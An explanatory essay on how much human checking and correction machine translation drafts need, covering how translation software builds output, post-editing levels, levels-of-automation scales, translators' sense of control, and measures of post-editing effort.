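# How Much Human Correction Imperfect Automated Systems Need

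## Reliable automation and automation that is imperfect by design

Automation means that a machine performs a function that a person used to perform or could perform. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave this definition its usual form in 2000. The machine may take over all or only part of the function, and they graded the possibilities on a ten-level scale. Moorkens and Guerberof Arenas apply the definition to translation in *Artificial intelligence, automation and the language industry*. The definition doesn't specify how much work remains for people, and the amount varies widely. Some automated systems run for years with hardly any human intervention, while others quickly produce work that a person then has to read through and repair. Machine translation (MT), the translation of text by software, has mostly been of the latter kind since the 1950s, and researchers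 have studied the repair work longer in MT than in any other field.

*Reliable automation* is a system that people expect to do its task correctly within its *operating domain*, the range of inputs and conditions in which it is meant to work, so that human action is the exception. A thermostat, for example, compares the temperature of a room with a target and switches the heating on or off. An aircraft's autopilot is far more complicated but works on a similar principle. Instruments measure altitude and heading, and software compares the readings with the values the pilots have set and moves the controls to close the gap. While the autopilot flies, the pilots' job is *monitoring*, which means watching a running system in order to step in when it fails.

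A translation system has no instrument comparable to a thermometer for measuring whether its French output means what the English text meant. Its operating domain is also hard to define, since people paste in whatever they have. So the output is a *draft*, a text that no person has checked yet. Someone who cares about the result has to do the *checking* (reading or testing the output for errors, whether or not there are any) and then the *correction* (repairing any errors found).

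### How software builds a translation

Current systems write a translation one piece at a time, whether they are specialised neural networks or general large language models (LLMs, networks that learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a text). A system would translate the English sentence "The trunk was full" into French roughly as follows.

1. The software cuts the English sentence into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The layers of the network adjust each list in light of the surrounding tokens, so that "trunk" near "elephant" ends up with different numbers from "trunk" near "car".
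2. From these numbers the network computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes first in the French sentence. Say "Le" gets 0.6 and "La" gets 0.3 (the figures are invented).
3. The software picks one. It may take the most probable token, or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, or keep several half-finished sentences going and compare them later.
4. It appends the token and computes a fresh set of probabilities, given the English sentence and the French so far. It repeats this until it picks the token that marks the end.

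Written out, the probability of a translation *y*, with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, for a source text *x* is a product:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*) × … × P(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*)

Training a specialised translation network means adjusting it until this product is high for the translations in the training data. An LLM generates a translation in the same way, except that the English sentence and the instruction to translate it are the earlier part of the text it continues. Its training data also differs, because most of the text is in one language at a time.

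Translating "trunk" into French shows what can go wrong. The boot of a car is *le coffre*, which is masculine, and a travelling trunk is *la malle*, which is feminine. Once the software has written "Le", *malle* is nearly impossible, so the choice of article decides the noun. If "Le" has a probability of 0.6 and *coffre* gets 0.8 after it, "Le coffre" scores 0.48. If "La" has a probability of 0.3 and *malle* gets 0.9 after it, "La malle" scores only 0.27, so the software favours the car boot. If the story is about a passenger on a steamship, but the ship appears only in a chapter the software never received, the software will write a grammatically flawless French sentence about the wrong object.

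The software does not compare the meaning of the French with the meaning of the English in any of those steps. Its probabilities reflect which words people, and often other machines, put in similar positions in the training data. This is a good proxy for meaning because translators mostly get things right, which is why the drafts are as good as they are. The proxy gets weaker where the training data are thin, or where the source text leaves out something that the target language has to express. Moorkens and Guerberof Arenas list the typical results: mistranslations that fluency makes hard to spot, gender and racial bias, and "hallucinations" that bear no relation to the source.

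Several recent systems check or revise their first draft. The programme of the 2026 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT, the field's annual evaluation), reproduced in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, includes entries with names like "Ensemble-and-Postcheck System" and "Verified Translation Agent". Extra passes may well catch many errors, but a checker that is also a language model works by the same word probabilities and can introduce problems of its own. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM on revising machine drafts in which most of the text was supposedly fine. With two early prompts, the model rewrote more than 99% of the documents and still left some of them in the wrong language. A stricter prompt fixed nearly all of the wrong-language cases, but the model still altered more than 98% of the documents.

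### What counts as imperfect by design

A system is *imperfect by design* if the people who release it know that its ordinary output contains errors, which someone must find or accept. The phrase can refer to several decisions.

The simplest kind of automation that is imperfect by design is a system whose known error rate people decide to accept. In *How to deal with errors in machine translation*, O'Brien (2022) calls machine translation "an imperfect technology" because it can translate one sentence accurately and then make a serious error in meaning or drop a phrase in the next. High average accuracy doesn't remove this difficulty. Suppose a system gets 99 sentences in 100 right, and a company uses it to translate a 500-sentence manual. About five sentences will be wrong, and nobody will know which ones. If the errors are independent, the chance that every sentence is right is 0.99⁵⁰⁰,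 or about 0.7%.

Developers also choose to accept a wide range of input, even though they could often get closer to reliable automation by refusing most of it. Older software that translated only Canadian weather forecasts did very well within that limit, but people want to translate everything, so general translation systems accept recipes, contracts and chat messages.

Output can also be imperfect because someone, often the customer, declines to pay for better. Moorkens and Guerberof Arenas report that companies now publish raw MT of online reviews and tweets because the risk is low and nobody will read the text for long. Even a single model can have a setting that trades price against quality. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that leaving the "reasoning" mode of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on while collecting its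 translations raised the cost significantly.

These three problems need different remedies. More money helps when the system is unreliable because a better one is too expensive, and narrowing the range of input fixes errors that arise because the range is too wide. If errors remain after both changes, someone has to check the output.

In a malfunction, by contrast, the system departs from what its makers built it to do, as when a server returns nothing or a bug swaps two files. Kocmi and colleagues found that some outputs from two of the models they tested were notices that the translation had failed. Such a failure is at least obvious to anyone who looks. The trunk sentence was not a malfunction, since every component worked.

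Output in the wrong language is harder to classify. Kanojia and colleagues used automatic quality scores to choose among many machine translations of 3,277 documents. A language identifier then flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language, nine of them incorrectly because it mistook Indonesian for Malay. Of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, most of it fluent. By the definition, this is ordinary imperfection, even though a customer would call it broken, because the networks ran as built and Russian is far more common than Kazakh in their training data. Unlike the trunk example, this error can be checked automatically, since software can identify the language of a text fairly well.

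The definition seems too broad, because taken literally it makes a pocket calculator imperfect by design. The calculator shows 1 ÷ 3 as 0.33333333, a wrong answer that its makers expected and its users accept. I think most engineers would agree that the calculator should be excluded because its rounding error has a known bound.

A user can decide once that eight digits are enough and then never need to check an individual answer. The definition concerns only errors whose size and location nobody knows before looking. On that reading, the calculator is reliable automation.

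A spell checker is imperfect by design. It will miss the error in "The cat is very protective of her pups" (O'Brien's example of a lexical error, where "pups" should be "kittens"), and it will underline many correct surnames. Its makers know it makes both kinds of mistake, but it only gives hints about a text that a person wrote, and ignoring a bad hint takes a second.

Automatic speech transcripts are imperfect by design, and how much correction they need depends on their use. For part of their 2025 test, Kocmi and colleagues transcribed videos with Whisper, a speech recognition model, and had translation systems translate the transcripts. Whisper sometimes invented text or left out the punctuation, and the organisers then used an older version; for Japanese they had to add a separate model to restore punctuation. The translation systems did worst on these speech texts, probably because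 of errors in the transcripts. The people who prepared the Czech reference translations corrected the transcripts against the videos before translating them. Someone who only wants to find the minute at which a speaker mentions Prague could use the same transcripts uncorrected.

### Post-editing, light and full

*Post-editing* is checking and correcting a machine translation against the source text. The name dates from when a person sent a text to the system, waited, and edited what came back. O'Brien describes the task as a form of revision in which the post-editor has to understand the source sentence and the draft, identify the errors, work out how to fix them, and make the changes.

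People have tried editing machine translations without the source text, which would save money on bilingual staff. Nunes Vieira (2019), in *Post-Editing of Machine Translation*, reports a 2014 study by Schwartz in which a subject specialist edited this way and over 90% of the sentences came out completely correct. But in comparisons of the two methods, editors who see only the draft usually make it more fluent but preserve the meaning less accurately than editors who see both texts. This may be because some errors, like the one in the trunk sentence, can't be detected from the French alone.

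The industry distinguishes two levels of post-editing. ISO 18587, a 2017 standard from the International Organization for Standardization, describes *light post-editing* as producing a "merely comprehensible" text, with no attempt to match a human translation. *Full post-editing* aims for a text comparable to a human translation. In 2010 the Translation Automation User Society (TAUS), an industry association, tried to make these levels more concrete. At both levels, the post-editor should get the meaning right, make sure nothing has been added or left out, remove offensive content, and keep as much of the raw draft as possible. Full post-editing also requires correcting grammar, key terminology, punctuation and formatting. Light post-editing does not require fixing style or restructuring sentences to improve their flow.

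O'Brien objects that the light and full levels are hard to tell apart in practice, and her examples are convincing. In one draft, teachers "could be training" (for "trained") to integrate languages in "early learn settings" (for "learning"). The full guidelines require both of these quick edits, while the light guidelines arguably require neither because the meaning is clear. Another draft "reiterates the instinct of modern language into the primary school curriculum". It needs heavy rewriting just to become comprehensible, so the light level takes more work here than the full level did in the first example. The labels confuse the quality of the result with the amount of effort, which depends mostly on how bad the draft was. Translators also dislike agreeing to produce merely comprehensible text, and clients dislike admitting that they ordered it.

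Adding more levels of post-editing doesn't obviously help. Nunes Vieira describes a 2019 experiment by van Egdom and Pluymaekers with four levels (minimal, light, moderate and full). Full editing mostly didn't improve readers' perception of the text more than moderate editing did, especially for informative texts. This suggests that telling post-editors what readers will do with the text is more useful than naming a level.

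### From full automation to the translator's assistant

In the early 1950s, the pioneers of machine translation wanted fully automatic, high-quality translation, and they saw post-editing as an undesirable last step until the machines improved. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first full-time researchers in the field, wrote in 1951 of the machine's "human partners", who in some schemes did not even need to know the source language. Nunes Vieira explains that the hope was for non-experts to tidy the text before and after the machine translated it, so that translation would depend less on scarce bilingual translators. By 1960 Bar-Hillel had given up on full automation. He gave the example "The box was in the pen". A reader needs to know how big boxes and pens are to see that the pen must be a playpen.

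In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which advised the US government, published a report that harshly criticized machine translation for its slow progress and poor output. According to Moorkens and Guerberof Arenas, the committee also dismissed post-editing as absurd. Most US funding for machine translation ended afterwards.

In 1980, in *The Proper Place of Men and Machines in Language Translation*, Martin Kay, a computational linguist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, proposed a different division of labour from earlier schemes, in which a person corrected the machine's output. He wanted to give the translator a good text editor, then add dictionary look-up, then other functions one at a time, and let the machine translate a passage only where the translator had learned to trust it. The translator would stay in charge and could ignore a bad suggestion.

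Commercial tools of the kind Kay proposed arrived in 1992. They search databases of past translations for similar sentences. Free online machine translation spread in the mid-2000s, and by 2010 many translation companies reported that post-editing was their fastest-growing service. Most professional tools now combine both approaches, so a translator may revise an old human translation in one sentence and post-edit a machine draft in the next.

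### How good drafts are now

WMT provides the best public evidence on current machine translation quality because bilingual people judge the output. In its main method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark each error in a segment (usually a paragraph) as minor or major, then score the segment from 0 to 100.

The 2025 round covered 60 systems on deliberately difficult texts. For news, speech and social media, the organisers used software to predict which documents would be hardest to translate and kept those. Kocmi and colleagues found that, even on these texts, the human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall, beat the other models in 14 pairs. The drafts still contain errors, but annotators often found the best ones at least as good as a professional's work, which has errors too.

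Translation quality varies widely by language, however. From the same 2025 judgments, Kanojia and colleagues selected the highest-scoring translation of each paragraph. These translations averaged 98.9 for English into Simplified Chinese and 98.4 into Japanese, but 88.9 into Estonian and 83.4 into Icelandic. So even choosing the best candidate with hindsight would have produced noticeably weaker Icelandic. Some of the gap may come from stricter annotators, since each language has its own.

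For 2026, WMT planned to have people judge every submitted system instead of using automatic scores to eliminate the weak ones. Kanojia and colleagues, who took part, analysed the judgments the organisers released in August and September. Their own entry was selected from the output of seven models, so it shows a mix of machine drafts rather than the best available.

| Translation | Errors per segment | Major errors per segment |
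|---|---|---|
| Human, from scratch | 1.22 | 0.30 |
| Human post-editing | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Kanojia and colleagues' machine selection | 1.58 | 0.55 |

The human rows cover only six of the 16 language pairs, so the comparison is rough. The type of text matters a lot as well: the machine selection had 0.57 errors per segment in software text, 1.05 in news, 1.85 in social media and 3.16 in speech. (A whole speech clip counts as one segment, which accounts for some of that last figure.)

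The choice of model made a large difference to the score. The selection averaged 81.4 points where it contained a draft from GPT-5.5 or Gemini, within about two points of the strongest systems on the same segments. It averaged 65.2 where it contained a draft from one of the smaller open models, 14 to 17 points behind the strongest systems.

Comparing language pairs takes more care because the mix of texts varies. English into German got the lowest raw score, 59.7, on only 68 documents, though few people would call German a difficult target for MT. The level of six strong systems, calculated by adding the reported gap to the selection's own score, is a somewhat better guide. It is about 88.5 for English into Japanese, 82.2 into Armenian, 81.5 into Kazakh and 76.5 into Belarusian. Armenian and Kazakh have far less training text than Japanese but are closer to it than their reputation would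 suggest, while Belarusian remains weak.

A person could leave error-free segments alone. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, count a segment as error-free if it scores at least 85 and the annotator marked no error in it. In the machine selection, the median score was 95 for software text and 90 for news, so more than half of those segments meet the score requirement, though some may have marked errors. The median was 80 for social media and 70 for speech, so more than half of those segments score too low to count as error-free.

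## What it means for a person to be in control

People use "control" for at least four things: producing the output, checking it, being able to overrule it, and being able to refuse the tool. A person can have some of these without the others, so a translator who keeps the good segments of a draft and rewrites the bad ones can seem to be in control of the result and still lack some of them.

### Four kinds of control in one job

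Suppose an agency hires a translator to post-edit a French machine translation of an English memoir. The machine has drafted everything except a short poem. She translates the poem herself and checks the rest of the French text against the English.

The agency has locked a fifth of the sentences because its software rated those drafts as good. The translator can read a locked sentence but can't change it. In one of them, "The trunk was full", the draft translates "trunk" as *le coffre*, the boot of a car, but the story needs *la malle*, a luggage trunk. She has checked the sentence and found the error, but she can only write to the project manager about it. She doesn't have final say over the poem either, since an editor at the agency can change her lines after she delivers them.

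She also cannot refuse the tool, because her contract requires the platform and its drafts. Her only alternative is to turn down the job. A colleague who works directly for a publisher might be free to ignore machine translation and produce the text himself. But if his deadline leaves no time to reread the book, he does hardly any checking.

A person can be held responsible for something they had very little control over. Readers may blame the translator for *le coffre* because her name is in the book. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a similar mismatch in industry, where 15 years of automation had created more and more jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do.

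### One scale from manual to automatic

The best-known models of automation treat control as passing step by step from the person to the machine. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) set out ten levels of automation for undersea vehicles that people steer from a distance. Many other fields have since adopted these levels. Later researchers usually cite them in the following form.

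1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
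9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for that.
10. It decides and does everything, and the person has no say.

The difference between levels 5 and 6 is easy to underrate because the software and the drafts can be the same. At level 5, the translator has to accept each draft sentence with a keystroke before the platform sends it to the publisher. At level 6, the platform sends every sentence at six o'clock unless she has changed it. If she is ill one day, a level 6 platform still sends all the drafts, while a level 5 platform sends none.

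A single number can't describe how automated a system is when it automates one part of a task and leaves another to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a task into four functions, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. On the agency's platform, software acquires information by searching old translations for similar sentences, analyses it by ranking the results, and decides on a wording for nearly every sentence. The last function, delivery, may be entirely manual, with a person sending the finished file.

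Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted to give designers a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They argued that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so designers should first look at how a given level of automation affects the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill.

Some researchers doubt that the levels can predict those effects. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people operate complex systems, agree with another researcher, Kaber, that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators actually do. They want research to move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real workplaces face. If they are right, the levels could still describe what the software may do without permission, which a designer needs to specify anyway. But the levels would no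 longer be a reason to expect, say, that operators at level 4 notice more errors than operators at level 6.

The levels are also incomplete as a description, because they show who authorises an action but not whether that person considers it first. A translator who accepts 400 sentences an hour without reading them is still working at level 5.

### Six levels borrowed from driving

Translation researchers have had their own scale since 1992, when John Hutchins and Harold Somers described a range from unaided human translation to fully automatic translation, with "machine-aided human translation" and "human-aided machine translation" in between. Modern tools mix the two middle categories so thoroughly that the labels no longer distinguish them.

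Christensen, Bundgaard and colleagues (2022), in *What motor vehicles and translation machines have in common*, proposed a replacement, a translation scale that is based on the driving scale of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) and has the same structure. On the SAE scale, a level-1 car either steers or controls its speed, and a level-2 car does both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the driver can stop watching but must take over when the car requests it. A level-4 car never needs the driver within its operating domain, and a level-5 car has no such limit.

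| Level | Who writes the translation | Who finds and corrects errors | Who responds to a system failure | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Translator | Translator | Translator | Not relevant |
| 1, assistance | Translator, with help from the system | Translator | Translator | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Translator | Translator | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Translator, when the system prompts | Limited |
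| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A translator who looks words up in an online dictionary is still at level 0, because the dictionary doesn't change her role. A database that retrieves old translations of similar sentences puts her at level 1. Post-editing is level 2, whether she edits a finished draft or the software adjusts its suggestions as she types. For level 3, Christensen and colleagues imagine a system that translates, corrects its own output within a narrow field, and hands over to the translator when necessary. The level depends on the features in use, so the translator on our imaginary platform drops to a lower level when she writes the poem.

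Level 1 fits translation badly. A car can steer without controlling its speed, but software can hardly take over either analyzing the source sentence or writing the translation without also doing the other. Christensen and colleagues raise this problem themselves and suggest it might be better to treat the two as one subtask.

The scale also leaves out one of the four kinds of control. Christensen and colleagues exclude "strategic" choices, including the choice of translation engine, from the translation task, following the SAE, which excludes the choice of destination from the driving task. The scale therefore places a translator who post-edits because she likes the drafts at level 2, along with one who post-edits because her contract requires it.

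### When the system has to ask for help

The most important step on the scale is from level 2 to level 3. At level 2 the translator looks for errors all the time, while at level 3 she waits for the system to prompt her, so correcting errors depends on whether the system can detect that something is wrong.

An automated car can often detect when it needs a human to take over. If a camera can no longer pick up the lane markings, the software registers the missing signal and requests a driver. For translation, Christensen and colleagues describe the equivalent as a hardware or software problem, such as a translation engine that stops working, or a text that is about to take the system outside its domain.

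Neither condition applies to *le coffre*. The engine is running normally, and an English memoir is well within the domain of an English-to-French system. The sentence is fluent, and the software gave it a high probability. So the system has no failure to report, and at level 3 the translator isn't checking the output.

A defender of the taxonomy could argue that finding errors is the system's job at level 3, so software that misses *le coffre* has not reached level 3. That makes the definition consistent, but people would have to check a large sample of a system's output before anyone could assign it a level. The SAE avoids this difficulty by defining a car's level by what its designers intend it to do. If translation levels work the same way, a company can move from level 2 to level 3 by telling its translators to stop checking for errors, even if its software has not improved.

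A designer could make the prompt depend on how uncertain the software is. Suppose again that "Le coffre" scores 0.48 and "La malle" 0.27. A rule that alerts the translator whenever the best score is below 0.4 lets the error through. A limit of 0.5 catches it but also flags many correct sentences, and with a high enough limit the translator is checking most of the text again, as at level 2.

Human translators also give no warning when they misread a word, which is one reason publishers pay for revision. But a translator who realises she doesn't know what kind of trunk the author means can ask, and translators often send clients such queries.

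Some translation errors do suit level 3. For example, when the output is in the wrong language, a language identifier can flag the document and alert a person.

A system's level also depends on the standard the customer sets. Christensen and colleagues allow the operating domain to include a quality level as well as a language pair and a type of text. An engine that translates hotel reviews is at level 2 if the website wants polished French, because someone has to correct the drafts. If the website only wants readers to get the gist, the same engine can run unattended and looks like level 4. Strictly speaking, though, the table has no row for this case, in which neither the system nor a person is finding errors.

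In 2018 a Microsoft team claimed that its engine translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Christensen and colleagues think such a system would probably count as level 4, though they note that other researchers were sceptical of the claim. Even if the claim was correct, it is still unclear who would find the engine's errors.

### How free the translator is to ignore the machine

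Nunes Vieira classifies post-editing by how much agency translators have. Other researchers define agency as the willingness and ability to act, but he uses the term more narrowly, to mean translators' ability to influence how much machine translation they use and how they use it. His classification covers much of what the six levels omit.

Automatic post-editing, where a second program corrects the draft and no translator takes part, is at the machine-centred end of his spectrum. Interactive translation is at the human-centred end, because the translator can use or ignore suggestions that adapt to what she types. Ordinary post-editing of a finished draft is in the middle, but its position depends on the working arrangement. If an agency requires untrained volunteers to start from the draft, the work is close to the machine-centred end. A professional who can choose whether to use the same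 draft to save time is much nearer the human-centred end. Under the ISO standard, the translator is a professional and may have other resources, but the usual advice to keep as much of the draft as possible reduces her freedom.

Christensen and colleagues criticise the spectrum because it leaves out translation done without machine translation and because it seems meant for readers who already know about post-editing. The first criticism is a little unfair, since Nunes Vieira explicitly restricts the spectrum to post-editing. But this restriction means the spectrum can't represent a translator who refuses to use machine translation at all.

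His own reservations are more fundamental. A translator's agency also depends on the client, the translation company and the particular commission, so the type of tool alone can't determine it. He adds that restrictions may change how translators use their agency without reducing it, since a translator who has to keep most of a draft may become more inventive in repairing it. If he is right about that, agency has more than one dimension, and the spectrum is a rough guide to only one.

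### High automation with high control

Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist who studies how people use software, argues that more automation need not mean less human control. His 2020 framework places the two on separate axes, and he says designers should usually aim high on both. One of his examples is the digital camera, which sets focus and exposure automatically while the photographer sees a preview, decides what to shoot and when, and can retake the picture.

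The steamship memoir supports him. If the agency removes the locks from its platform, the engine drafts the same number of sentences, but the translator can now change all of them. Her control has increased even though the amount of automation hasn't changed. A single scale of how much the machine does can't represent that change.

The two axes may not stay independent over a working day. Suppose a translator who used to write 2,000 words a day now receives 8,000 words of drafts a day. She has a quarter of the time for each sentence, so she will use the buttons less, even though they all still work. Shneiderman could reply that such a job offers little human control whatever the interface looks like. That seems right, but then control depends on deadlines and pay as much as on the software, and a designer can't guarantee it. Laws that require human oversight have the same problem.

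Some machines also have to act faster than a person can. Shneiderman accepts this and puts airbags in the quarter of his diagram with high automation and low human control. He claims that designers can often achieve both high automation and high human control. Translation looks like a favourable case, because a decision about a sentence can usually wait a minute.

A more serious weakness is that "human control" is still treated as a single axis. The translator with the locked sentences has full opportunity to check, partial power to overrule and no power to refuse, so it isn't obvious where she belongs on it.

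### What translators say about their own control

Jiménez-Crespo (2024), in *Exploring professional translators' attitudes towards control and autonomy*, drew on Shneiderman's framework to ask translators in the United States how much control they thought they had. He recruited them through professional associations and social networks. Over two weeks in May 2024 he received 52 responses, and the scores below come from the 41 that were complete. Respondents gave each answer on a slider from 0 to 100.

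| Question | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Can you choose which tools to use, or turn them on and off, to suit the task? | 81 |
| How much control do you have over the tools you use? | 76 |
| Do you have autonomy in how technology enters your daily work? | 73 |
| Would you like more control over the tools you work with? | 67 |
| Do you use some tools because clients or agencies require it? | 48 |
| Will you have control over how AI enters the translation process? | 47 |

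The fall from 76 now to 47 in the future is the most striking result, but the two questions differ in more than the date. The first asks about the tools a translator currently uses, many of which she chose. The second asks her to imagine working on a platform that runs on AI, and whether she will control how AI enters the process. A freelancer who chose her own software could expect to lose control on someone else's platform with or without AI. Answers about the future also varied widely, from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 26.

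More experienced translators expected to keep more control. The correlation between years of work and expected control was 0.43, so experience accounts for about 18% of the variation in the answers. More experienced translators also reported somewhat less pressure to use particular tools (correlation −0.33).

Jiménez-Crespo then asked who would be in control if the translator was not. Other people or companies made up 73% of the answers, led by software developers and big technology companies with 27%. Agencies and clients accounted for 14% each, and project managers for 10%. Algorithms or machines accounted for only 6%, which would be three mentions if there were 49 in all, as the percentages suggest.

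He concludes that translators attribute their expected loss of control more to other people in the industry than to AI itself. The answers fit that reading, but the question was about who would hold control, and a translator can name a technology company while fearing its software. Still, in the memoir job the engine only wrote *le coffre*, and the agency locked the sentence.

Further responses up to mid-June brought the sample to 50. In *Human-Centered AI and the Future of Translation Technologies*, Jiménez-Crespo (2025) sorted the respondents' written answers by theme. Between 25 and 45 people answered each question. They tended to use "control" for what happens during the work, such as whether a tool is easy to use and whether they can switch it off. "Autonomy" was more about their working conditions, such as whether a client imposes a tool and whether they can afford to reject the job.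 One freelancer worried that a client who dictates the technology is starting to treat them as an employee. Another respondent reported having no autonomy but being happy with the team's tools.

All four kinds of control appear in these answers. Respondents objected to locked segments and wanted the power to reverse a machine's approval. Several considered themselves responsible for the final text and concluded that they should choose the tools. When asked what AI might take from them, respondents most often mentioned the shift to post-editing, and some described this as losing the first draft. One wrote, "I feel humans will become proofreaders". A translator in creative fields didn't even want to see suggestions, because they would get in the way of new ideas. That translator needs to be able to switch the tool off, because they can reject a suggestion only after seeing it.

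Jiménez-Crespo and Rodríguez (2025), in *Is it AI or PE that worry translation professionals*, found that worries about AI in the same survey mostly repeated older worries about post-editing, quality and who has the final say. They attribute this partly to translators' limited use of AI. None of the 41 respondents reported having to use a large language model, so their expectations were guesses about a way of working that few of them had tried.

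The sample is small and probably not typical. Recruitment through associations and personal contacts favours well-connected professionals, and only people in the United States could take part. Of the 41 who gave scores, 34 were freelancers, who can turn down a job more easily than an employee can turn down an assignment. That may have raised the scores for present control.

The sample's figure for the use of large language models, 37.7%, is not comparable to the 37.2% in a survey of 600 professionals, because the first is the average position on a slider from "never" to "always" and the second is the share of translators who had brought AI into their work at all. Jiménez-Crespo nevertheless cites the closeness of the two figures to argue that the sample could represent US translators.

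## How much work correcting a machine translation takes

In his 2001 book *Repairing Texts*, the translation researcher Hans Krings divided the effort of post-editing, or correcting a machine translation, into three kinds, and most later studies use his terms. *Temporal effort* is the time the job takes. *Technical effort* is the deleting, inserting and reordering needed to turn the draft into the finished text. *Cognitive effort* is the thinking behind those changes, such as working out what the source sentence means and deciding whether the draft matches it.

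### Measuring time, edits and thought

Translation software records when a translator opens and closes each segment, but these times are an unreliable measure of work because a long pause can mean hard thinking, a dictionary search or a phone call. Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, used logs from which the software had deleted every stretch of more than two minutes without activity. This removes coffee breaks but also long searches for a term. Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, found a logged time of 1,482 seconds per word, which is too long to have all been work. They counted at most ten seconds per word of thinking before the first edit, and they warn that the choice of filter greatly affects the results.

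Researchers measure technical effort either by comparing the draft with the finished text or by logging the editor's keystrokes. *Time Is Effort* (2025) lists both methods in its short survey of the field. Researchers can measure cognitive effort only indirectly, through how often and how long editors pause, where they look on the screen, and what they say when they think aloud.

### Counting edits with HTER

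The most common measure of technical effort is HTER, the human-targeted translation edit rate. A program compares the draft with the corrected text and looks for the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other. Then it divides by length:

HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) / (words in the corrected text)

A shift moves one or more consecutive words to another place and counts as one edit. If a corrected sentence has 20 words and differs from the draft by five edits, its HTER is 5/20 = 0.25, which many papers write as 25%.

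Suppose the draft of another 20-word sentence, a safety instruction, omits the word "not", so that readers would open a valve that must stay shut. Inserting the word is a single edit, so the HTER is 1/20 = 0.05. The five edits in the first sentence may all have been to commas and synonyms. Because HTER weights every edit equally, a dangerous draft can get a better score than one that is only clumsy.

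It also leaves out changes that an editor made and then overwrote before reaching the final text. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn, in *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity* (2016), had nine professionals post-edit Spanish machine translations of English news and logged every insertion and deletion. Two of the nine had almost the same HTER, 50% and 51%. But one made 3.5 insertions and deletions per word and the other 7.6, because the second kept overwriting earlier corrections. The first took 3.0 seconds per word and the second 6.3. The slowest translator made relatively few edits by either measure, but left the editing window more than 100 times per text on average, probably to look things up.

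The HTER score depends on the editor as well as the draft. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, gave French machine translations of research abstracts to four people with a background in translation or linguistics and to 16 researchers in language technology. The translators' HTER averaged 8%, and the researchers' was more than ten percentage points higher. On the 24 abstracts that both groups edited, the drafts averaged 175 words, the translators' versions 177 and the researchers' versions 196. Most of the researchers' extra edits may have had little to do with translation errors, since the organisers had encouraged them to edit abstracts of their own papers, which authors like to improve.

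### When correcting takes longer than translating

Four quantities decide whether a draft saves time. Let *c* be the time a translator needs to check one draft sentence against the source, *f* the extra time to repair a faulty one, and *s* the time to translate a sentence from scratch. Let *p* be the share of draft sentences that are faulty. The translator has to check every sentence but repairs only the faulty ones, so a sentence takes *c* + *pf* on average. Correcting is faster than translating when

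*c* + *pf* < *s*, or equivalently *p* < (*s* − *c*)/*f*

The fraction on the right is the *break-even error rate*.

Suppose, for illustration, that translating a sentence from scratch takes 60 seconds, checking a machine draft of it takes 25 and repairing a wrong draft takes another 50. The break-even error rate is (60 − 25)/50 = 70%, so the drafts save time even if two sentences in three are wrong. If the drafts are equally good but checking takes 45 seconds, perhaps because the text is a contract and every term matters, the break-even rate falls to (60 − 45)/50 = 30%.

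A translator still spends *c* on each sentence of a faultless draft, because they can't know it is faultless without checking. With a checking time of 25 seconds, no draft can make the translator more than 60/25 = 2.4 times as fast. With 45 seconds, the limit is 1.33 times. Improving the software also saves less and less relative to the effort that remains. At a faulty share of 10%, the 25-second checker spends 30 seconds per sentence, only five of them on repairs.

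The formula assumes that checking finds every error. It also assumes that all repairs take equally long, although a translator can delete a hopeless draft and start again, which keeps *f* from rising much above *s*. Finally, it treats *c* and *p* as independent, but they are linked because a fluent sentence with a subtle error may take longer to check than an obviously broken one.

Zouhar and colleagues measured something close to *c*. They mixed existing human translations in with the machine drafts, and the professionals who edited them couldn't tell which was which. The editors spent 3.17 seconds per word on the human translations, about half the 6.00 seconds that translating from scratch took. They changed some of the wording, so checking alone took a little less.

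However, checking time depends on the task. In a second round, other professionals revised the texts and spent 5.31 seconds per word on the same human translations when nobody had edited them first. These revisers also had to classify errors, which accounts for some of the difference.

### Timing studies from before 2025

Terribile analysed ordinary paid work instead of running an experiment. Her data covers 90 million words that 879 freelance linguists translated for one company, TranslateMedia, between January 2019 and June 2021, in 11 language pairs. Translators did about 66 million of the words from scratch, and post-editors corrected machine drafts of the other 24 million or so. Both groups aimed for publishable quality, and a second linguist revised everything. Most of the texts were marketing.

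On average, post-editing was 66% faster than translation, which means it took about 40% less time per word. The difference varied widely by language pair. Post-editing was 130% faster from English into French but 7% slower from English into Swedish. The middle half of post-editing jobs ran at 530 to 1,440 words per hour, compared with 330 to 820 for the middle half of translation jobs.

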